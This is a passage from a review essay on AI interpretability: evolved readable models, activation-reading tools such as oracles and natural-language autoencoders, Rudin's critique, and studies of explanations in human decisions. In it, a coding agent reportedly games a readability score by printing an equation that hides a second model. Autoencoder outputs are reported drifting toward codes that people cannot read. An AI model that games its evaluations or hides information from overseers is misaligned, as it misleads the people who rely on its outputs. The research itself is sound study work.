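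HingeEBM first fits a set of straight-line pieces and, if these leave enough of the variation unexplained, adds a more flexible model to correct the errors. It then prints a single linear equation that simplifies the first stage and leaves out the second. In the researchers' demonstration, x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below, but the printed equation gives it a slope of 1.54 everywhere. When x₂ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the true relationship gives −0.6 and the printed equation gives −3.19. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is not what the program fitted.

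This makes the pair of scores less impressive, because accuracy was measured on the 65 benchmark datasets and readability on the small artificial ones. On simple data the corrector may never switch on, so the equation can be close to the whole model, but on complicated data the corrector may account for much of the prediction. The scores therefore don't show that HingeEBM is accurate and readable on the same data. In eight of the ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agent had designed the display separately from the predictor.

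The benefit of the search also depends on the reader. When the researchers ran the search again with the newer GPT-5.4 as the reader, one of the best evolved models had a readability of 0.73. Ordinary linear regression had 0.69 at the same accuracy rank, so here the search gained very little.

### Better analyses, with a language model as the judge

In a more practical test, Singh and colleagues examined whether agents do better work with the evolved models. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an expert analysis. Four agents answered the questions, first with standard tools and then with a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared their analyses with the experts' and scored them from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the gain as a share of the largest gain possible,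 which would bring the score to 10.

| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Improvement | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% | 56% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% | 55% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% | 52% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% | 34% |

An agent might do better simply because its instructions recommend a package. To check this, the researchers used the same wording to recommend two existing packages of interpretable models. The two Copilot agents' scores changed by between −2.4% and +3.4%, and Codex's scores rose by just under 3%. The evolved package therefore had an effect beyond that of the recommendation itself.

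The analyses may not have improved as much as the scores did. GPT-4o graded them, and it had also been the reader in nearly all the searches that produced the models, so the package may be tuned to what GPT-4o rates highly. The grader had experts' analyses to compare with, which should limit this bias but may not remove it. On a set of mortgage data, HingeEBM's coefficients led agents to report a small effect of gender, and the score for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. The agents may well have been right to report that effect, but if the hidden corrector was active, the coefficient described only part of the model, and the agents could not have learned this from the printout.

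### Turning a network's activity into text

An agent that inspects a language model has no equation to read, only the activations at each token. The simplest way to get words out of them is the logit lens, which needs no training. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer, and lists the words the model would then be most likely to write. Three more elaborate tools give an agent fuller text:

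| Tool | What the agent supplies | What training rewards | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled sparse autoencoder | An activation | Rebuilding the activation from a few features | The active features, with labels added later |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | Correct answers to questions with known answers | An answer in words |
| Natural-language autoencoder | An activation | A description from which a second model can rebuild the activation | Four or five short pieces of text |

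*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early way to label features automatically. The researchers took the 20 fragments of text on which a feature was most active and gave five of them to GPT-4, with the feature's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 generated a label for what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

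Labeling has since become cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labeling 540 features for about $50, including $45 to score the labels. Software can also use the scores. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that discards features whose labels predict their activity poorly. It explains each prediction by listing the labels of the remaining features that contributed most.

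*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes, however, that a good score can't distinguish a label for what a feature responds to from a label for something that usually occurs alongside it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) finds that some features, especially rare ones, stop firing when the same text is reworded. The model may therefore still be representing "trouble repaying" even if an agent doesn't see it among the active features.

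An *activation oracle* lets the agent ask about something directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after a row of placeholder tokens, and add one of the model's activations to the oracle's own state at each placeholder. They then train the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

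- questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone it is supposed to adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict the words that came just before or after the activations

The oracle was not trained on activations from any model with an implanted secret, but it could sometimes find such a secret. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. When asked a single question, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked at the models' internals.

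That still leaves many wrong answers, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often answers with little basis because it was never trained to express uncertainty. Other answers are too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers had this problem. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle can also fail to put into words a concept that is present in an activation. Some newer oracles take input from more of the network, such as the one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which receives activations from every layer.

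A *natural-language autoencoder* needs no question. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of the text leading up to each activation. Then the first copy gets a reward when the second rebuilds the activation accurately, and the second learns to rebuild it better. They measure success by the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

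FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

This "fraction of variance explained" is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

A high value doesn't mean the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what it does. Similarly, "the one in the red folder" could identify the applicant's file without explaining why the lender refused her. More training can also make the tool less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but performance on some auditing tasks could fall if training went on for long.

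Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions often get the theme of a text right but the details wrong. For instance, a description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. An agent is well suited to applying this rule because it can count how often a claim recurs across dozens of descriptions.

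### What a strong reader could still gain

Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation computed from an input and a prediction that it already has. Agents should come closer to that reader as they improve, so a strong agent should gain only from an explanation that gives it information it lacks or saves it computation. This is a puzzle for anyone who expects machines to be the main readers of explanations.

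The printed models mostly save computation, because an agent with the data and the fitted model could work out the effect of each input by running the model. This fits the BLADE results, in which the strongest agent gained least, even as a share of the possible gain. It also fits the inverse question, where GPT-4o had all the information but failed at the algebra. An agent that can run code would solve that equation in one line, so readable printouts may lose some of their value as agents improve. The saving should last longer for models so large that an agent would need a huge number of runs to learn what drives their outputs.

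The tools for reading activations could provide information that a transcript lacks, such as signs that a model suspected it was being tested. But they help an agent only if they reveal something the agent could not have guessed from the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested all three tools in *Would This Change Your Answer?* and found that none helped agents predict a model's behavior better than the transcript alone, partly because the tools' hints were often noisy or repeated what the transcript showed.

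### Whether people could still check

The main objection is that people may be unable to check explanations in a format that only machines can read. If one agent fits the credit model, another reads its description and a third writes to the applicant, the loan officer may see only the letter. He then could not tell whether the reason it gives is true or only plausible.

This has already happened on a small scale. In some early experiments without the initial training on summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions turned into garbled text that no person could read, while the second copy of the model kept getting better at reconstruction from them. The training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from their style prevented this. To look for hidden codes in the final version, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated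 them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the quality of the writing declined steadily during training, and the researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

The evolved models have almost the opposite problem. The search favored short equations, shallow trees and few inputs, which people also find easy to read. A loan officer could easily read HingeEBM's equation but would have no reason to suspect that a second model was adjusting the scores. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their score measures readability for people, and leave that to future user studies. They also take the cheating as evidence that the score is imperfect, and suggest hiding the test questions from the coding agent. They further propose adapting the search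 to help people and agents work together.

Other researchers would rather use language models to keep people from falling further behind. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, hope that conversations with models will teach people concepts that only the models have now. The two programs are compatible in principle, since an agent could read a million descriptions and then teach a person what it found, though the person would still need some way to check what the agent taught. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat automation as one of six directions for research on model internals, and discuss guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

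Printed models can be checked simply, without trusting an agent. The lender could apply the printed equation to 1,000 past applicants and count how often its decision differs from the model's. If HingeEBM's corrector mattered, that count would show it, and a loan officer or a regulator could understand the result. Descriptions of activations are harder to check because nobody has an independent record of what an activation means. People would have to test what follows from a description, for example by removing whatever supposedly made the model suspicious and running the model again.

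## The view that important decisions should not rest on after-the-fact explanations

A lender with an equation that nearly matches its credit model could use the equation instead. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people to be able to directly read the models used for decisions that can do serious harm, such as those about bail, medical treatment and credit. More recent critics would keep opaque models, have experts test and certify them, and stop trying to explain them to users.

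### An explanation that is wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the explanation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so any explanation that leaves the original in use must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

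Suppose the loan rule is secret. Someone who has watched the lender's decisions might conclude that it "refuses anyone with a missed payment". This is wrong about the applicant's neighbor, who earns 40,000 and got the loan despite a missed payment. It correctly predicts a refusal for a person who earns 10,000 and has missed one payment, but for the wrong reason, because a clean record would only have raised her score from −1 to 2, which is still too low for a loan.

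Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made the second kind of mistake when it analyzed COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

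Rudin's first step holds only for explanations meant to imitate the whole model. "With 5,000 more income, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the loan rule, but it is too incomplete to replace the rule. She objects to incomplete explanations too. A heat map of the pixels an image classifier relied on can be almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so it doesn't show how the classifier used those pixels. Yet she accepts partial explanations of readable models. If a lender refuses anyone who meets one of several hundred conditions, she thinks the lender can show an applicant just the condition that applicant met.

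Readers can also sometimes tell where an explanation is wrong. Anyone who can run both the model and its imitation can find the cases where their outputs differ, such as the neighbor's. Cases where the imitation gives the right answer for the wrong reasons are harder to find, and a 90% agreement rate doesn't show how many there are. A refused applicant usually can't run either model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where people would need them most.

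Even so, a partly wrong explanation can be useful. A debt adviser who knew only the summary about missed payments would probably guide clients better than one who knew nothing. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. The last benefit seems the weakest, since the doctor may cite a reason the system never used.

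Rudin describes a neural network that relied partly on the word "portable", which marked the type of equipment, when reading X-rays, and she concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. Her argument is much stronger for a refused applicant, who needs the reason in her own case to be right, than for a developer looking for faults, who needs only one good clue and can check it.

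### How well readable models predict

A lender would still have a reason to keep an opaque model if it predicted much better. Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models necessarily do, particularly on tables of meaningful inputs such as age and income. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three. Short rules also reduce the chance of typing mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

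COMPAS is easy to match because experts designed it by hand and it is, Rudin suspects, a fairly simple formula that its owner keeps secret. Her better example is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Readable models did just as well as opaque ones on the data, and one won a prize.

Rudin argues that limited data usually allow many different models to predict almost equally well. She calls these models the *Rashomon set* and expects a large set to contain at least one simple model. Results in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) fit the first part of this argument. Two very different opaque models, XGBoost and TabPFN-3, scored within 0.033 of each other on each of eight mostly clinical datasets.

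Direct comparisons with readable models are less favorable to her view. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds together a curve for each input and optional terms for pairs of inputs. The paper used Elo ratings, which depend on how often one model beats another. In one version of the leaderboard, a carefully tuned EBM was rated 1292 and the top model 1569, which implies that the top model would beat the EBM about 83% of the time. The EBM would beat an untuned random forest, an opaque model rated 1000, about as often. But Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so a lender can't tell from these ratings how much accuracy it would give up by using the EBM.

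How much performance a model gives up to be readable also varies from task to task. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and pair terms in models such as the EBM are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. Koike's alternative adds up 15 simple hill or valley shapes, each defined over two inputs. The table compares it with other readable models on two datasets. The diabetes score is the probability that the model ranks a person with diabetes above one without.

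| Model | Error in predicting bike rentals (lower is better) | Diabetes score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM with single inputs only | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| BAM, with 15 hills and valleys | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs of inputs | 49.4 | 0.831 |

The simplest model loses almost no accuracy on the diabetes data, but on the bike rental data its error is nearly three times that of the EBM with pairwise interactions, which is the hardest of the four models to read.

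Rudin suggests two laws. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The other would only require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. The second suits this evidence better, because it would make a lender measure, on its own data, any accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. But building a good readable model takes work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Opaque models can help with some of this work. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes using them to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should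 include.

A readable model's reasons can also be somewhat arbitrary. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, points out that different sets of curves can describe the same data equally well. If every applicant's rent were exactly a third of her income, a lender could replace "2 × income" with "6 × rent" and make the same decisions. Each version would accurately show how it reached a decision, but a rejected applicant would learn from one that her income was too low and from the other that her rent was too low. Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage because experts can pick the version that makes most sense to them.

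### People with a readable model in front of them

Rudin expects people to notice what a readable model leaves out. For example, she thinks a judge who could see the COMPAS model would realize that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested a similar expectation in four experiments with 3,800 people.

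Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Some had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight facts. Some could see the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others could not.

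In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-input model guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments they followed the predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, even though most would have made better estimates by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this odd combination and predicted far too high a price. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). Their estimates were therefore worse, and the later experiments tested why.

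| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices close to the US median | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about the unusual layout | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

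Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the strange layout because the coefficients overloaded them with information. People may also have stuck too closely to their own earlier guesses of the model's prediction, which were closer to its overly high prediction when they could see how it worked. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the harm still appeared when there was no warning. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices, which also suggests overload. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) similarly found that 1,000 participants made more mistakes in working through a model as the number of operations rose.

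The participants were lay people using one linear model, and judges or loan officers who used the same model every day might learn its gaps. The experiments also don't support post-hoc explanations, since no participant saw one. But they show that people can see a model's whole rule and still miss a mistake that follows directly from it. Asking people for their own estimate first, or warning them about unusual cases, may help more than showing them the coefficients.

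### Certified systems in place of explained ones

Rudin's remedy is hard to extend beyond tables of data. She gives one example with photographs, a network that identifies a clay-colored sparrow by comparing its head and throat with stored pictures of such sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on, although their measure of similarity was still learned. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for large language models, which have no known interpretable equivalent.

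Afroogh and colleagues still think that explaining such models to users is a mistake. They turn Rudin's argument into a paradox. If an explanation matches a model completely, the model was never opaque. If it doesn't, someone needs a third model to explain the gap between them, then a fourth, without end. The second part of this argument seems wrong, since people can use an explanation without a full account of its errors, just as a walker can use a sketch map without a second map of what it omits.

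Their practical proposal does not depend on the paradox. It has four components:

| Component | What people would do |
|---|---|
| Interactive AI | Experts in each field work with developers, test the system's outputs by agreed procedures and certify its performance |
| AI epistemology | Researchers work out when a system's output counts as scientific knowledge and how others can test it |
| User-sensible AI | Professionals pass on verified outputs in a form that suits each group, such as children or patients |
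| Model-centered interpretability | Specialists study models' internals to find faults, steer behavior and check safety, without presenting the results to users as reasons for decisions |

Instead of an explanation, a user would receive a result that qualified experts had verified. It would usually come from a professional she already trusted. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to taking acetaminophen, a painkiller that people have used safely for decades because clinical trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

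One weakness of the comparison is that tests cover only the cases someone tries. Human bodies change little from one decade to the next, but a lender's applicants and a hospital's equipment can change within a year. The network that relied on the word "portable" might pass every test in hospitals where that word was associated with illness, and then fail elsewhere. Knowing how a model works helps testers choose their cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model's coefficients, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed their unusual apartments accordingly. The proposal would be stronger if it required certifiers to use the findings of the specialists in its fourth component.

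Afroogh and colleagues admit that experts have their own biases, that verification could slow deployment, and that powerful interests might take control of the process. They also worry about a new divide between people with access to certified experts and people without it.

Certification also doesn't tell a refused applicant whether the decision about her was right, which she is likely to ask. If the lender's model is certified as right about 95% of applicants, she still doesn't know whether she is one of the other 5%, or whether a clerk recorded her missed payment by mistake. Someone who takes a painkiller can at least tell whether the pain has gone. An expert who reviewed her file might find the mistake, but experts can't review every file, and European law already gives her a claim to an explanation. If the lender used the two-line loan rule and showed it to her, she could recalculate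 her score without the missed payment and see that she should have scored 6 and got the loan.

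## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Most experiments on explanations put someone in the position of the loan officer, who gets advice from a model and makes the final decision. Typically, one group decides alone, one sees the model's prediction, and one sees the prediction with an explanation. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*. They asked 4,302 people recruited online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and concluded that explanations improved performance.

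The effect of an explanation is the difference between how well people decide when they see a model's advice with the explanation and how well they decide when they see only the advice. Researchers sometimes compare people who see both with people working alone instead, but that difference includes the benefit of the advice itself.

*Complementary performance*, or synergy, is a more demanding standard, which requires the person and the model together to do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates it with two tasks from another team's work. The model was equally accurate on both tasks, but people were more accurate on one than on the other.

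| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The model helped people with both tasks, but on the hotel reviews they would have done better by copying its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model.

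### The pooled results

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. (Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite this as a meta-analysis of 370 studies.) The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Whether people got explanations made no significant difference to either result.

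The analysis could have missed a modest effect of explanations because it pools conditions with and without them across experiments that differ in their tasks, models and participants.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares advice with explanations to advice without them. Across 7,706 participants in classification tasks, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, so it isn't surprising that individual experiments disagree. Advice with explanations beat no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction.

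Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomization or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference.

The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), looks more favorable to explanations. AI agents searched for papers on generative AI, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. Human-AI pairs showed larger gains over people working alone in experiments that included explanations (p = 0.002). But this is again a comparison across experiments, and the ones with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. The researchers tested many such factors without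 correcting for the number of tests, and call the results exploratory. In the experiments that also measured the model alone, the pairs still did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

Explanations have a clearer association with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation across 90 studies. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a literature review, describes experiments in which explanations slowed people down or increased their mental workload, which accuracy scores don't measure.

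### Accepting right and wrong advice

Trusting a model more helps people only when its answers are right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested people who received advice from a model about as accurate as they were. Person and model together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

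The effect of accepting more advice on accuracy depends on how people treated the advice before. Suppose a loan officer must either approve or refuse each applicant, and the model is right for 80 out of 100 applicants. The table shows two invented officers who both accept more advice when it comes with an explanation.

| Officer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
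|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical, no explanation | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Skeptical, with explanation | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Discerning, no explanation | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Discerning, with explanation | 97% | 58% | 86% |

The skeptical officer's accuracy rises 9 points without the officer getting any better at telling right advice from wrong, and it would rise even more if the officer accepted everything. The discerning officer's accuracy doesn't change, because the extra mistakes cancel out the extra correct decisions. Whether accuracy improves therefore doesn't show whether people understood the explanations or ignored them. Researchers need to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

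*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from the model. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Software could point out such inconsistencies when they occur.

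### Tests with professionals

In a 2023 trial in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. Clinicians know the task, so we might expect them to use explanations better than people recruited online. The 457 clinicians in the trial diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73% of the time without a model. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without the images and by 9.1 points with them. The images should have helped clinicians notice the bias, but the difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

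*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which fraud analysts judged past online purchases using a model's risk score. The researchers knew which purchases had been fraudulent. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third attribution method did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone.

In Chen and Talwalkar's second study, participants standing in for academics matched papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. Those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's score, though most of them thought the highlights helped. The researchers then built a tool that highlighted similar passages in the paper and in the reviewer's own work. People did better with this tool than with the score alone or the standard explanations. The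 tool shows people evidence about the match they have to judge, rather than explaining the model.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer workplace experiment that used explanations in ordinary prose. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries in a competition for health innovations. Some evaluators got no advice, some got a recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some got both a recommendation and reasons for it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts, and the advice came from GPT-4, now an old model.

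Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations without explanations improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not. Evaluators followed the explained recommendations more often, especially those to reject an entry, even when a separate expert panel thought the entry should go through. The panel's opinion is a reasonable but imperfect standard, since nobody yet knows which of these innovations will succeed.

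At least one result with professionals is positive. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also notes that some clinicians relied too much on AI when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

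### Whether readers can check the answer

Researchers have several theories about why explanations so often fail to help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader verify the model's answer. For example, solving a maze is slow, but anyone can quickly check a route that a model has drawn. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. A feature attribution can show a loan officer that a missed payment lowered an applicant's score, but the officer still has to guess whether the applicant would repay.

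Several results fit this theory. Sources let people check a language model's answers, and the reviewer-matching tool let them compare the relevant passages themselves. The theory may also explain why explanations helped unusually much on the law school admission test mentioned earlier, since a reader can check an argument against the text of the question.

The engineering exam study by Palod and colleagues fits less well. Few participants could check the answers, yet seeing the model's full reasoning raised their acceptance of correct answers much more than of incorrect ones. Perhaps incorrect reasoning looked worse even to people who couldn't follow it, but the groups were small, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

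Guo and colleagues reject the theory, arguing that information can be useful without revealing the right answer if it helps people decide when to use what they know. If the loan officer learns that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants, he still won't know whether a particular shopkeeper will repay, but he'll have a reason to rely on his own knowledge of her business. Explanations seem to help a great deal when they let people check an answer, but they can probably help in other ways too.

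### Whether readers stop to think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, think people accept wrong advice because they form a general rule about whether to follow the AI and seldom make the effort to examine the explanation for each case. They tested three ways to make people think first: asking for a decision before showing the advice, making people wait for it, and showing it only on request. As a group, these *cognitive forcing* designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this acceptance most, which may discourage companies from using them.

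Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments suggest the same thing. Showing people the model's coefficients no longer clearly did harm when they gave their own estimates before seeing the model. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people paid more attention to explanations that surprised them. They could therefore miss a wrong answer that comes with an ordinary-looking explanation.

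But people can also read an explanation carefully and neglect the case itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's gaze while they considered changes to a shift plan. With explanations on the screen, they looked more at the explanations and less at the plan. They welcomed the explanations but accepted about as much advice as before, with about the same confidence. Something similar may have happened in Lane and colleagues' experiment, where, Wright reports, the researchers think persuasive text replaced the evaluators' independent checking.

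If so, making people spend longer on the explanation could make things worse, and it would be better to have them look at the evidence first. Adding a step doesn't always help, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbots, which raise the same problem although they are not explanations. People followed the chatbot's recommendation 71.7% of the time without warnings and 53.7% of the time when warnings appeared during the conversation. When a cognitive forcing step was added to the warnings, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate without warnings.

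### Whether the task left anything to add

Guo and colleagues think that in many experiments even a good explanation could add little. To show this, they reanalyzed two earlier studies. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews in Lai and Tan's study, and judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The changes in the table are relative to people who had the model's advice but no explanation.

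| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Best of four kinds | +0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Beer reviews | Worst of four kinds | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

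None of the four kinds of explanation for the book and beer reviews, including highlights chosen by experts, changed accuracy by more than 2 points.

Guo and colleagues argue that people had a lot to gain from explanations because they are bad at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, people's decisions reflected only about a fifth of the useful information in the text. In the other study, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the poor results before anyone ran the experiment.

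That prediction is easier to make in hindsight, and the studies differ in other ways. In the study of book and beer reviews, for instance, people who got no explanations could still see how confident the model was.

The random highlights are a bigger problem for this account. They contain no information about the model's reasons and almost none about whether a review is fake, yet the gain from them was 70% as large as the gain from the LIME highlights. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from the content of the explanation. The remaining difference may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap so much.

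The most likely cause is that any highlighting made the model look more competent, so people followed it more often. Like the skeptical loan officer, they were doing badly enough that accepting more advice of any kind improved their decisions. Lai and Tan's original results support this, since showing explanations alongside predictions gave about the same accuracy as simply telling people that the model performed well. Another possibility is that the highlights made people read the reviews more carefully.

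If an explanation is worth what it adds to a decision, the gain of 0.07 still counts. But a lender who wanted that gain would do better to tell its loan officers how accurate the model is. Random highlights would presumably make a bad model look competent too, whereas people could tell from a truthful accuracy figure that it was bad. The result also suggests that an experiment cannot show that an explanation's content helped unless it compares the explanation with a placebo, meaning a random or otherwise empty one.

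### Whether readers get a chance to learn

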